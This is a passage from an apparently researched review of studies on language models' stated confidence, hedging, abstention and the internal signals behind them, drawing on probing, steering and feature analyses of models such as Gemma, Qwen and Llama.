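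Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, how often they would answer it correctly. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". Models trained on trivia could tell to some extent which mathematics and programming problems they would solve, but their predictions on these tasks were poorly calibrated. A model could succeed by learning which questions are hard for everyone. As a partial check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different texts. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own success than each other's.

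The researchers read these measures of confidence from token probabilities or from an output they had trained for the purpose, so none of them is stated confidence. The results are good evidence that these models contained information about whether they would be right, but a model can contain such information and still output "98%" as its confidence in every answer.

### Numbers, hedges and token probabilities

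Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with token probability in 80 models. Each model answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The prompt asked for a short explanation, a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and told the model to hedge if it was unsure. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, then read each reply with the confidence number removed and rated how sure it sounded.

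On average, these hedging scores had lower calibration error and higher AUROC than either the stated numbers or the token probabilities. The AUROC figures for five of the models show where the advantage came from:

| Model | Accuracy | Stated number | Token probability | Hedging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 26% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
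| GPT-4o | 73% | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Grok 3 | 77% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Hedging tracked correctness much better than stated numbers did for the weak models, and about as well for the strong ones. Tao and colleagues give a reason to discount the gap among weak models. Small models often ignored the instructions and gave garbled replies, which Llama 4 Maverick rated as unsure. These replies were often wrong, so the ratings looked informative even when the model hadn't hedged. Llama 4 Maverick could also answer 79% of the questions itself, so it may have recognised some wrong answers and marked them down, although it was told to rate only how certain the reply sounded. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that models express uncertainty better in words than in numbers.

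Two other findings from the study seem more secure. Confidence separated right from wrong answers better in subjects such as mathematics and physics than in law and history, with an AUROC more than 10% higher. This is discouraging for questions that depend on remembering a fact, like the one about Urban. For the larger models, repeated answers were also more informative than a single reply. When Qwen3-32B answered each question ten more times, agreement between its answers had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with about 0.70 for each of the three single-reply measures.

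Hedging words are useful to readers only if they mean roughly the same thing from one answer to the next. That meaning can differ from the human one, since readers could learn that a model always writes "perhaps" when it is 90% sure. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use hedges consistently by their own standards. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling further answers and calculating the share that didn't contradict it. They defined the value of a hedge as the average internal confidence of the sentences that contained it. If a model wrote "probably" in three sentences with internal confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, then "probably" had a value of 0.7 for that task.

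Across 13 models and 11 sets of questions, these values predicted the internal confidence of new sentences from the same task fairly well, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. The error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29 when the new sentences came from a different task. For most models, the same hedge, such as "probably", also tended to go with higher internal confidence on tasks where the model was more accurate. Hedges may have done well in the study of 80 models partly because all the questions came from one benchmark.

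Most models' hedges ranked in a similar order from task to task, but Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the expressions. Without that category, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. With models like these, a reader can learn something from whether an answer is hedged, but little from the choice of hedge.

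### How the measuring method changes the result

Studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is the better guide to correctness. Kim and Kang found that the token probability of a fixed answer varies with the prompt, and that this variation can change which of the two looks better. They made 20 comparisons, one for each combination of five models and four sets of questions.

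| | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 0.702 |
| Token probability, after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Token probability, after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 |

A researcher would conclude that stated confidence is clearly better when using the bare question, but clearly worse when using the original prompt. In 8 of the 20 comparisons, the winner changed by more than chance could easily explain. Most of the difference came from the wording of the instruction, such as whether it asked for a short guess. The effect was much smaller when the models chose from lettered options, and the winner under AUROC never changed in that format.

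The original prompt seems fairer for judging what a model could use when it answers, since the model never gave its answer after the bare question. With that prompt, these small models' token probabilities contained more information about whether their answers were correct than their stated confidence did.

Kim and Kang also supplied answers themselves and asked the models only for their confidence in them. A correct answer got just 0.056 more confidence on average than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The two answers got the same confidence in 46% of these pairs, and the wrong one got more in 22%. On the trivia questions, where the answer key lists several correct spellings, using the main spelling instead of the first alternative raised confidence by 0.114, about twice the average difference between correct and wrong answers. Answers taken from unrelated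 questions got an average confidence of only 0.18, so the models rated absurd answers low but didn't reliably rate plausible wrong answers below correct ones.

### What stated confidence predicts

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right from wrong answers. But in the same experiments, stated confidence helped predict which questions a model would decline to answer, after controlling for token probability. This is odd if stated confidence is simply an estimate of whether the answer is right.

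*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (June 2026), a follow-up by the lead researcher, Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind, used a two-phase experiment. In the first phase, the model answered a question and then rated its confidence, either from 0 to 100 or by choosing one of ten categories described in words. This phase's prompt did not mention abstaining. In the second phase, the model was given its answer again and chose whether to commit to it or abstain. A fictitious user would see the answer if the model committed and "I don't know" if it abstained.

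Of the eight models, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered without step-by-step reasoning. The other four, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode, reasoned first. The first four each took two multiple-choice tests, one of short factual questions and one of science and mathematics problems, which gives eight combinations of model and test.

For each kind of confidence, Kumaran calculated two AUROCs. One is the usual figure for correctness. The other is the chance that a random answer the model later committed to had higher confidence than a random answer it later withheld. The difference between them measures how much better the confidence predicts the model's decision than the truth:

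gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

| Models without reasoning | Stated confidence (worded classes) | Calibrated token probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC for correctness | 0.53 to 0.65 | 0.62 to 0.80 |
| Gap | +0.05 to +0.26 | −0.06 to +0.14 |
| Median gap | +0.13 | +0.02 |

Token probability predicted the decision about as well as it predicted correctness. Stated confidence was worse than token probability at predicting correctness, but in all eight combinations it predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness. The pattern was much the same when confidence was stated as a number from 0 to 100 instead of in words. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

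### Whether abstention is just a threshold

A simpler explanation for the gap is that a model's stated confidence is only a rough estimate of whether it is right. Suppose the model abstains whenever this estimate is below 60%. Every answer it gives then has higher confidence than every answer it withholds, so the AUROC for abstention is 1. The AUROC for correctness could still be 0.6, because a rough estimate will be high for some wrong answers and low for some right ones. The gap would then be 0.4, even though the stated confidence reflects only an estimate of correctness.

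Kumaran tries to rule this explanation out. He uses token probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence that its answer is right, and subtracts the part of stated confidence that token probability predicts. If a model usually states 80% when its token probability is 0.7, but states 90% for one particular answer, the residual for that answer is +10 points. He argues that, on the threshold account, the residuals are measurement noise and should predict neither correctness nor abstention. If stated confidence also includes a readiness to commit, the residuals should predict abstention but not correctness.

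The residuals predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64. For correctness, the median was 0.49, no better than chance. In several combinations the AUROC was clearly below 0.5, so in those cases answers given more confidence than their token probability suggested were more likely to be wrong. When Kumaran instead removed from token probability what stated confidence could predict, the remainder still predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

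This is strong evidence that these models' stated confidence added little information about correctness beyond token probability, but weaker evidence against the threshold account. The residuals would fail to predict abstention only if the noise arose while the model was reporting its confidence and had no effect on its decision whether to answer. If the model misjudges its chance of being right, that can affect both its stated confidence and its decision. For example, someone who overrates their knowledge of history will state high confidence and volunteer many answers without being right any more often. We would normally say this person is trying to judge whether they are right and doing it badly. The residuals would look the same for someone whose "90%" only means "I'm willing to say this".

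Kumaran allows that stated confidence can be a genuine estimate of correctness without being accurate, so the disagreement may be partly about words. On either account, a user who sees "90%" learns more about whether the model would keep its answer than about whether that answer is true.

Still, every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones on every test, by 3 to 26 percentage points. Unlike the parrot's, an "I don't know" from these models therefore carried some information about whether they would have been right.

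### Reasoning models and internal activity

The four reasoning models took four tests, including very hard questions that they had to answer in their own words. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test, with a median of 0.16. Token probability was less clearly the better guide to correctness here. Kumaran could calculate it in only seven combinations, and stated confidence had the higher AUROC for correctness in four of them. A reasoning model has usually settled on its final answer before writing it, so the last token's probability is close to 1 and doesn't reflect any earlier uncertainty. The finding that token probabilities are more informative than stated confidence may therefore not apply to current reasoning models.

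Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's internal activity just after it had answered, before any mention of abstaining. He trained one probe to predict from this activity whether the answer was correct, and another to predict whether the model would later commit to it. The correctness probe reached an AUROC of 0.66 and the decision probe reached 0.94. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity. Just before the answer, a probe for the decision reached only 0.68, so much of the signal seems to form as the model answers.

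The comparison between 0.66 and 0.94 is a little unfair, because the model's later decision depends only on the model and the prompt, while correctness also depends on the world. Even a perfect reading of the model's internal activity couldn't reveal every falsehood it had learned. The more interesting result is that the model had largely settled whether it would stand by its answer before anyone asked.

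To test for cause and effect, Kumaran took the direction in Gemma 4's activity that separated high from low stated confidence, and removed the part it shared with the corresponding direction for token probability. Pushing the activity along the remaining direction towards low confidence made the model abstain more often, and pushing it the other way had a smaller effect. So something that is associated with stated confidence and separable from token probability can influence whether the model says "I don't know". It is less certain that this tracks the model's ignorance, because stated confidence tracked correctness only weakly.

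### Correct answers that the model doesn't know

All these tests mark answers as right or wrong, so they count a lucky guess as a right answer. Suppose a model either knows the answer to a four-option question or picks an option at random, and it gets 60% right, which is about what the models without reasoning achieved on Kumaran's factual test. It would then know about 47% of the answers and guess the other 53%. About a quarter of those guesses would be right, adding 13 percentage points to its score, so more than one in five of its right answers would be lucky guesses.

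Suppose the model's stated confidence tracks its knowledge perfectly, at 100% when it knows the answer and 25% when it is guessing. Its calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is only 0.89 because lucky guesses count as right answers with low confidence. A model can therefore score lower for correctly recognising that it was guessing. Guessing was probably easier in the real test, where one question asked who had received an engineering award and offered "Golden Gate", which is not a person, as an option. Still, luck can't explain the AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65 for stated confidence, which are well below 0.89.

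Asking for free-form answers makes lucky guesses rarer but doesn't eliminate them. For example, Vienna is a good guess for the birthplace of almost any Austrian architect.

### Asking the same question in other words

Researchers can learn more about what a model knows by asking the same question repeatedly. P(IK) was an early step towards this, because its target was the fraction of a model's answers that were right rather than whether a single answer was right. Some later studies also change the wording of the question.

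In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B made on factual questions. When a model got a question wrong, they asked it again in up to 30 wordings, varying the instructions and sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation. If none did but the model expressed doubt at least once, they put the question in a separate category for expressed uncertainty. About ten rewordings were enough for fairly stable labels.

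| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions asked only for an answer | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| One instruction also allowed "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

The fall in confabulations from 36% to 4% does not by itself show that models can recognise their ignorance, because a model that said "I don't know" at random could produce a similar table. The models expressed doubt about most of the questions they never got right, but a single expression of doubt in any version of a question was enough to stop it counting as a confabulation. The labels also don't show how often the models said "I don't know" to questions in the semantic illusion column, because one right answer put a question there regardless of what else the model said. To show that the models were selective, one would have to compare how often they abstained on questions they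 sometimes got right and on questions they never got right.

Kim and colleagues treat a semantic illusion as a sign that the model has the relevant knowledge but applies it inconsistently. Other studies are similarly generous in crediting models with knowledge. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) counts one right answer among several rewordings of a question as strong evidence that the model has the knowledge, but warns that this doesn't make the model reliable. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) tests whether models recognise other names for household objects, and counts a name as unknown to a model only if the model fails on all five wordings of the question.

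This rule is much weaker than the safety condition, under which a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. For a typical semantic illusion in the experiments of Kim and colleagues, only 17% of the rewordings produced the right answer from Gemma and 13% from Llama. A model that is wrong this often could easily have been wrong on the attempts it got right. Under the weaker rule, Llama's "Zara" would be a semantic illusion because other attempts produced "Vienna", and Llama would count as having access to Urban's birthplace, even though it doesn't know where he was born under the safety condition.

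The generous rule is still useful for engineers, because an error that disappears under another wording may need only a better prompt, while one that persists probably requires new information. But it is the wrong rule for deciding when a model should say "I know", which would require rewording the questions the model got right and checking that it still gets them right. Kim and colleagues reworded only the questions the model got wrong, so they could not detect any lucky guesses among the right answers.

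*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) used 7,731 facts, each with a list of possible answers and five wordings. A model scored statements such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran" by the probability it assigned to the text, and the highest-scoring statement counted as its answer. The researchers used the Brier score to compare several ways of calculating confidence. This score is the average squared difference between confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better.

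For Qwen3.5-9B, confidence from a single wording had a Brier score of 0.155. Counting how many of the five wordings gave the same answer was hardly better, at 0.153. When Kissling and colleagues averaged the model's confidence over the wordings, counting zero for any wording that led to a different answer, the score fell to 0.095. Averaging also gave the best Brier score for the other models they tested. A model can give the same answer five times with little confidence each time, which a count of agreement doesn't measure. The result shows that confidence from one wording leaves out useful information, but because these confidences come from token probabilities, it doesn't show that models state more accurate confidence after seeing several wordings.

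A right answer under every wording doesn't guarantee safety. Llama might answer "Vienna" however we ask about Urban, only because it is a good guess for an Austrian architect. Rewording the question wouldn't reveal this, since every version is about the same man. Similarly, to reveal Henry's luck in front of the only real barn, we would have to show him a facade. For Llama, we would have to ask about similar Austrian architects born in Graz or Salzburg, and see whether it still answers "Vienna" with the same confidence.

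## How a stated confidence is produced inside the model

Llama's 98% confidence in Zara could reflect a poor assessment of the answer or only a tendency to write high numbers. Researchers can't easily distinguish these with behavioural tests, so they have begun to trace the computation that leads from the answer to the number.

A language model processes text in layers. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. A mechanism called attention also lets the computation at one token use activations from earlier tokens, but never from later ones. A request for confidence that comes after an answer therefore can't affect the activations at the end of that answer.

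### What the methods can establish

A probe that predicts a property from a model's activations better than chance shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the wrist, but the child doesn't use their wrist bones to answer when asked their age. To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes.

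| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probing | Predict a property from activations | The information is present |
| Steering | Add a chosen direction to the activations | Activity at that place can change the output |
| Patching | Corrupt the input, then restore the original activations at one place | That place holds enough information to restore some of the output |
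| Noising | Replace the activations at one place with an average | The output normally depends on that place |
| Attention blocking | Stop one token from using another's activations | Information normally travels along that route |

Steering can change a model's stated confidence, but this doesn't show that the steered activations normally determine it. Negative results from noising and blocking are also hard to interpret, because the information may reach the output by another route.

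### A confidence stored after the answer

The main experiments in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on trivia questions. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, showed the model a question and its earlier answer, followed by a line break and instructions to rate how likely the answer was to be correct. The model had to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and the model then gave its rating.

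The model might compute its confidence at that final colon, after reading the instructions. Or it might have computed it by the line break after the answer, and only retrieve it at the colon.

To test this by steering, the researchers averaged the activations for 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 rated "No chance" to get a direction. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction didn't just separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised the model's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. This effect was largest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62, while the effect of steering at the final colon was largest in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect on the ratings.

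In the patching experiment, replacing the answer's tokens with an average over other answers lowered the confidence ratings to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations in a single layer at the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. Doing the same at the next token recovered none.

The researchers transplanted line-break activations from one question to another to rule out the possibility that the line break only stores the answer, which the model then assesses at the colon. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse transplant raised the low-confidence answer's rating. Transplants between answers with similar ratings also brought in material from a different question, but they did not consistently raise or lower the rating.

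The researchers then found the route the information takes by blocking attention. For this experiment they used a shorter prompt, which asked for a digit from 0 to 9, because information could travel indirectly through the long instructions in the original.

| Blocked link | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final colon to the question and answer | about 10%, the same as a control | none |
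| Line break to the answer | about 20% | 22 to 28 |
| Final colon to the line break | about 21% | 30 to 36 |

The model gathers information from the answer at the line break and later retrieves it at the colon. Blocking that retrieval left about four in five ratings unchanged. The researchers regard this route as the dominant one in their experiments, but not the only one.

The researchers also asked whether the stored confidence is just token probability. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, such as the average and the lowest, together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. They conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, rather than only registering how easily it produced the answer.

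That conclusion is plausible, but the 38% comes from probing layer 40, well after the layers where changes at the line break had the most effect, so the model may not use all of that information. The six summaries also describe only the answer the model gave, not how probable other answers were. Most importantly, a richer signal isn't necessarily more accurate. Gemma's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, while average token probability reached 0.75.

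Even so, these results are a serious problem for the view that a model invents its confidence on request. Vandeventer and colleagues are right that the reply is "more text", but in Gemma an assessment formed before the request helps select that text. It is less certain that the model forms such an assessment whenever it answers a question, because the prompt began with a statement that the model would see an answer it had given before, which might suggest that a review is coming.

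The patching and transplant results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. In Magistral, replacing the line-break activations with an average had no effect, probably because the written reasoning before the answer contained much of the same information.

### From confidence to abstention

A model that has an internal confidence might use it to decide whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this in four phases, using 1,000 four-option factual questions.

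In the first phase, the models had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the token probability of the choice, adjusted to improve its calibration, and asked for a stated confidence separately. In the second phase, they added a fifth option, abstaining, and told the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

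GPT-4o's token probability from the first phase predicted its abstentions much better than the question's difficulty, the question's wording or how easy it was to find relevant Wikipedia text. The model abstained about half the time when this measure of confidence was 77%, and less often when it was higher. However, confidence explained less than half of the variation in abstention.

The third phase used steering, which requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers switched to Gemma 3 27B. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%.

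This effect is large, but it is weaker evidence about confidence than it seems. To find the steering direction, the researchers contrasted questions on which Gemma's best answer was much more probable than abstaining with questions on which the two probabilities were closer. The direction therefore partly represents the choice between answering and abstaining, so we should expect adding it to change how often Gemma abstains. A further analysis attributed 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in the rule for using it, but it has the same problem because its measure of confidence includes the probability of the abstention option.

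In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, which varied from 0 to 100%. Higher thresholds led the models to abstain more often, and the confidence measured in the first phase still helped predict which questions a model would decline. The researchers therefore propose that a model first forms a confidence and then compares it with a threshold.

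The models didn't apply the thresholds literally. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time under an instructed threshold of only 46%. Gemma hardly abstained at all until the researchers reworded the prompt, and they chose the new wording from twenty candidates because it reliably produced abstentions. The two stages describe how confidence and instructions combine in the model's behaviour, and the researchers don't claim to have found two separate parts in the network.

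The argument that models can't honestly say "I don't know" holds only if they lack any internal signal that both tracks ignorance and affects whether they answer. These experiments make it likely that Gemma has a signal that affects whether it answers, but the signal tracks ignorance only weakly. Gemma got 59.2% of its answers right when steered to decline two thirds of the questions, compared with 53.7% when steered to answer nearly all of them. A probe on its activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, so the model may have had little information about its own errors on these obscure questions.

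### When better information doesn't reach the number

Other researchers think that models have good information about their own errors but fail to state it. Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, mostly using versions not yet trained as assistants. In one prompt, they asked the model to solve a problem and didn't mention confidence. In another, they asked how confident it was that it could solve the problem and told it not to try.

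One probe was trained on activations at the end of the first prompt, before the model had written anything. For Qwen2.5 7B, this probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model solved each problem in 50 attempts. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence.

Each probe picks out a direction in the space of possible activations. Miao and Ungar measured the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so the directions for accuracy and stated confidence were almost exactly at right angles.

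The two quantities could still be related even though their directions are at right angles. On a hillside that rises to the north, for example, you can estimate someone's elevation from how far north they are. Two further checks are more convincing evidence that, in this setting, the model's stated confidence had little to do with its chance of success. Removing the ten directions that best predicted accuracy left a probe with 96% to 99% of its ability to predict stated confidence. Those ten directions alone explained at most 5.6% of the variation in stated confidence.

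The model had no answer to assess when it stated its confidence, though, so it couldn't have used the route that the Google DeepMind researchers found, which starts from the answer's tokens. A student who had to rate their chances on a maths problem at a glance might not judge them well either.

Miao and Ungar also tried a prompt that asked for a confidence and a solution together. They compared the direction in the model's activations that separates high from low stated confidence with the direction that separates high from low accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the two directions were somewhat similar, with a cosine of up to 0.26. With the joint prompt, they were opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a problem interferes with judging it. But the joint prompt asked for the confidence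 first, so the model hadn't written any reasoning when it stated the number. Any interference could have come only from preparing to solve the problem.

They then used the first probe to correct the stated confidence. For each question, the probe estimated the model's chance of success, and steering moved the stated confidence towards that estimate. On maths problems, calibration error fell from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B, from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5 7B.

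Miao and Ungar conclude that poor stated confidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit", and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for Gemma 3 4B. The correction shows that the activations contain useful information and that researchers can adjust the stated confidence to match it, but not that the model could have used the information without help. The probe learned from the model's record of right and wrong answers, and the steering then changed the model's stated confidence to match the probe's output. The probe may also have learned mainly to recognise problems that are hard for any model.

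### Numbers that hardly move

A stated confidence can also fail in a simpler way, by being nearly the same every time. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two models with about 2 billion parameters that answer questions about images. The models picked the name of the dish in each of 100 photographs from four options. Ferdous then repeated the test with blurred, darkened, tilted and otherwise damaged copies.

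One of the models, Qwen2-VL, stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, even in severe low light, where its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%. The other, SmolVLM, usually gave no number at all. Ferdous compared Qwen2-VL's stated confidence with the average token probability of its answers:

| Images | Wrong answers per 100 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
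| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undamaged | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Very low resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Token probability looks far better than stated confidence in the first four rows, but these contain few errors, and the figures for undamaged images depend on a single photograph. In severe low light, where there were many errors to detect, token probability did no better than stated confidence. The title therefore makes the models sound better than they are. Qwen2-VL's token probabilities contained information about its occasional errors that its stated confidence left out, but neither measure was much help in detecting errors when the food was barely visible.

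In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They studied two models with 3 billion parameters and repeated some of the work on one with 7 billion. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the conversation with the correct one and had the model rate that instead. They focused on cases where this sharply lowered the model's confidence, and traced the difference to a small set of components in the middle and later layers.

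These components responded to whether the answer was the model's own, but little to whether it was true. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, for example, the model had wrongly answered "architect". Across many such questions, Zhao and colleagues tried four kinds of replacement in Qwen2.5 3B and measured the model's internal preference for high over low numbers.

| Replacement | Example | Change in preference for high numbers |
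| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | "politician" | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | "political leader" | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | "priest" | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase | "board game" | −8.68 |

A model that was assessing the truth should have favored "politician" over "board game". But the researchers had selected cases in which the truth lowered the model's confidence. In cases where the truth raised it, they found a different set of components, with no overlap among the top ten. The finding therefore explains how some confident errors arise, but doesn't show that stated confidence is always unaffected by the truth.

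Steering these components reduced calibration error, from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama 3.2 3B on one set of questions. An ordinary relabelling of the scores, with no change inside the model, reduced that error to 0.008. But as with Model A, a model can become well calibrated without getting better at recognising its errors.

### Hedges, abstention and numbers in one model

In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) used short logic puzzles to compare three ways of expressing uncertainty in Qwen3-4B. In one puzzle, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. When asked whether the pencil is in the blue box, the model should say that it might be. If the puzzle also rules out the red box, the model should say that it is.

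The model always expressed certainty when it should have. When the puzzle left the answer open, it wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases if it could hedge with words such as "might", in 27% if it could say "I don't know", and in 80% if it had to give a score from 1 to 5.

To find out why, the researchers used a transcoder, which breaks a layer's activity into many features that are easier to interpret. They picked out the 20 features that contributed most to expressions of uncertainty and the 20 that contributed most to expressions of certainty. Suppressing the uncertainty features reduced correct hedging from 99% to 0%, but suppressing the certainty features left the model just as certain as before. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that the model is certain by default and hedges only when a few dedicated features override that default.

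They then tripled the strength of the uncertainty features on the puzzles where the model had been wrongly certain. This corrected 32 of the 34 hedging errors and 30 of the 82 abstention errors, but only 1 of the 241 score errors. The researchers boosted the features only where the model had been too certain, so any change that made it more doubtful in general would also have looked like an improvement. Still, the same features evidently influence both hedging and abstention, but hardly affect the score.

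The scores may understate the model's performance. The prompt asked the model how confident it was about the answer without having it answer first. Someone who sees that the puzzle doesn't settle where the pencil is could reasonably be fully confident that the right answer is "it might be". The uncertainty also comes from the puzzle rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge, so the same features might not respond when the model has forgotten, or never learned, where an architect was born.

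### How far the findings fit together

The findings conflict less than they appear to, partly because the models were rating different things.

| Study | Models | What the model rated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* | Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Magistral Small 24B | An answer it had already given |
| *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* | Gemma 3 27B; behaviour only for GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B | An answer it had already given |
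| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, Llama 3.2 3B | An answer it had already given, or a replacement |
| Miao and Ungar | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B | Its chance of solving a problem it hadn't yet tried |
| Ferdous | Qwen2-VL 2B, SmolVLM | An answer in the same reply |
| Mazzaccara and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | The answer to a question it hadn't yet answered |

A model can assess its answer before anyone asks it to, but that assessment can still be a poor guide to the truth. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this is partly because some of the components that produce the stated confidence are biased towards whatever answer the model gave. This fits Kumaran's later finding that stated confidence tracks how likely a model is to keep its answer better than it tracks whether the answer is correct.

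The harder disagreement is over how much better the unused information is. Miao and Ungar predicted success on maths problems well, but the probe on Gemma's activations barely predicted success on obscure facts. The type of question may explain the difference. A model can often detect that a maths problem is hard, but a false birthplace it has learned may be internally indistinguishable from a true one. If so, reading out the unused information better would improve stated confidence much more in mathematics than in biography.

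Size probably matters too. The evidence for a stored, informative assessment comes mainly from a model with 27 billion parameters, while the nearly constant numbers come from models with 2 to 4 billion. No one has run all these tests on the same models with the same prompts, so the effect of size is hard to separate from that of the method. Only Magistral wrote out its reasoning before rating its confidence. None of the models that researchers examined internally is close in capability to the most capable systems of late 2026.

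The models Miao and Ungar studied include Llama 3.1 8B, which gave the answer "Zara" a confidence of 98%. Steering could move the average stated confidence of its assistant version anywhere from 11% to 96%, so that model can state a low number. We can't tell from these experiments whether anything in its activations marked "Zara" as a bad answer.

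## Internal signals of what a model knows

If a model had an internal signal that tracked its ignorance and affected whether it answered, the argument that models can't honestly say "I don't know" would fail. But Gemma's confidence signal poorly predicted the model's errors on obscure facts. Ignorance may be easier to detect from the question than from the answer. For example, a model that learned nothing about Joseph Urban in training could detect that his name is unfamiliar before it tries to name his birthplace.

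### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They started with base models, which have learned only to continue text, and had them complete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. They discarded the names in between.

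They then applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active almost only at the end of known names, and others almost only at the end of unknown ones. The most general features distinguished known from unknown names across all four types. For example, one feature for known names was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and one for unknown names was active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

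The researchers tested whether these features affect abstention in the chat version of the smaller model, which Google had trained to refuse some questions it couldn't answer. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every question about unknown names, as well as one about a famous basketball player. Removing the feature made refusals much rarer. The removal is better evidence that the model normally relies on the feature, because the strengthened feature was about twice as large as the model's usual activations. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

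The features came from the base model, so they formed as it learned to predict text, and later training seems to have connected them to refusal. They probably also help with prediction. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced later layers' attention to the name, which the model normally uses to retrieve facts about it. This result is a good reason to reject Quattrociocchi and colleagues' inference from the next-word objective that models have no internal monitors.

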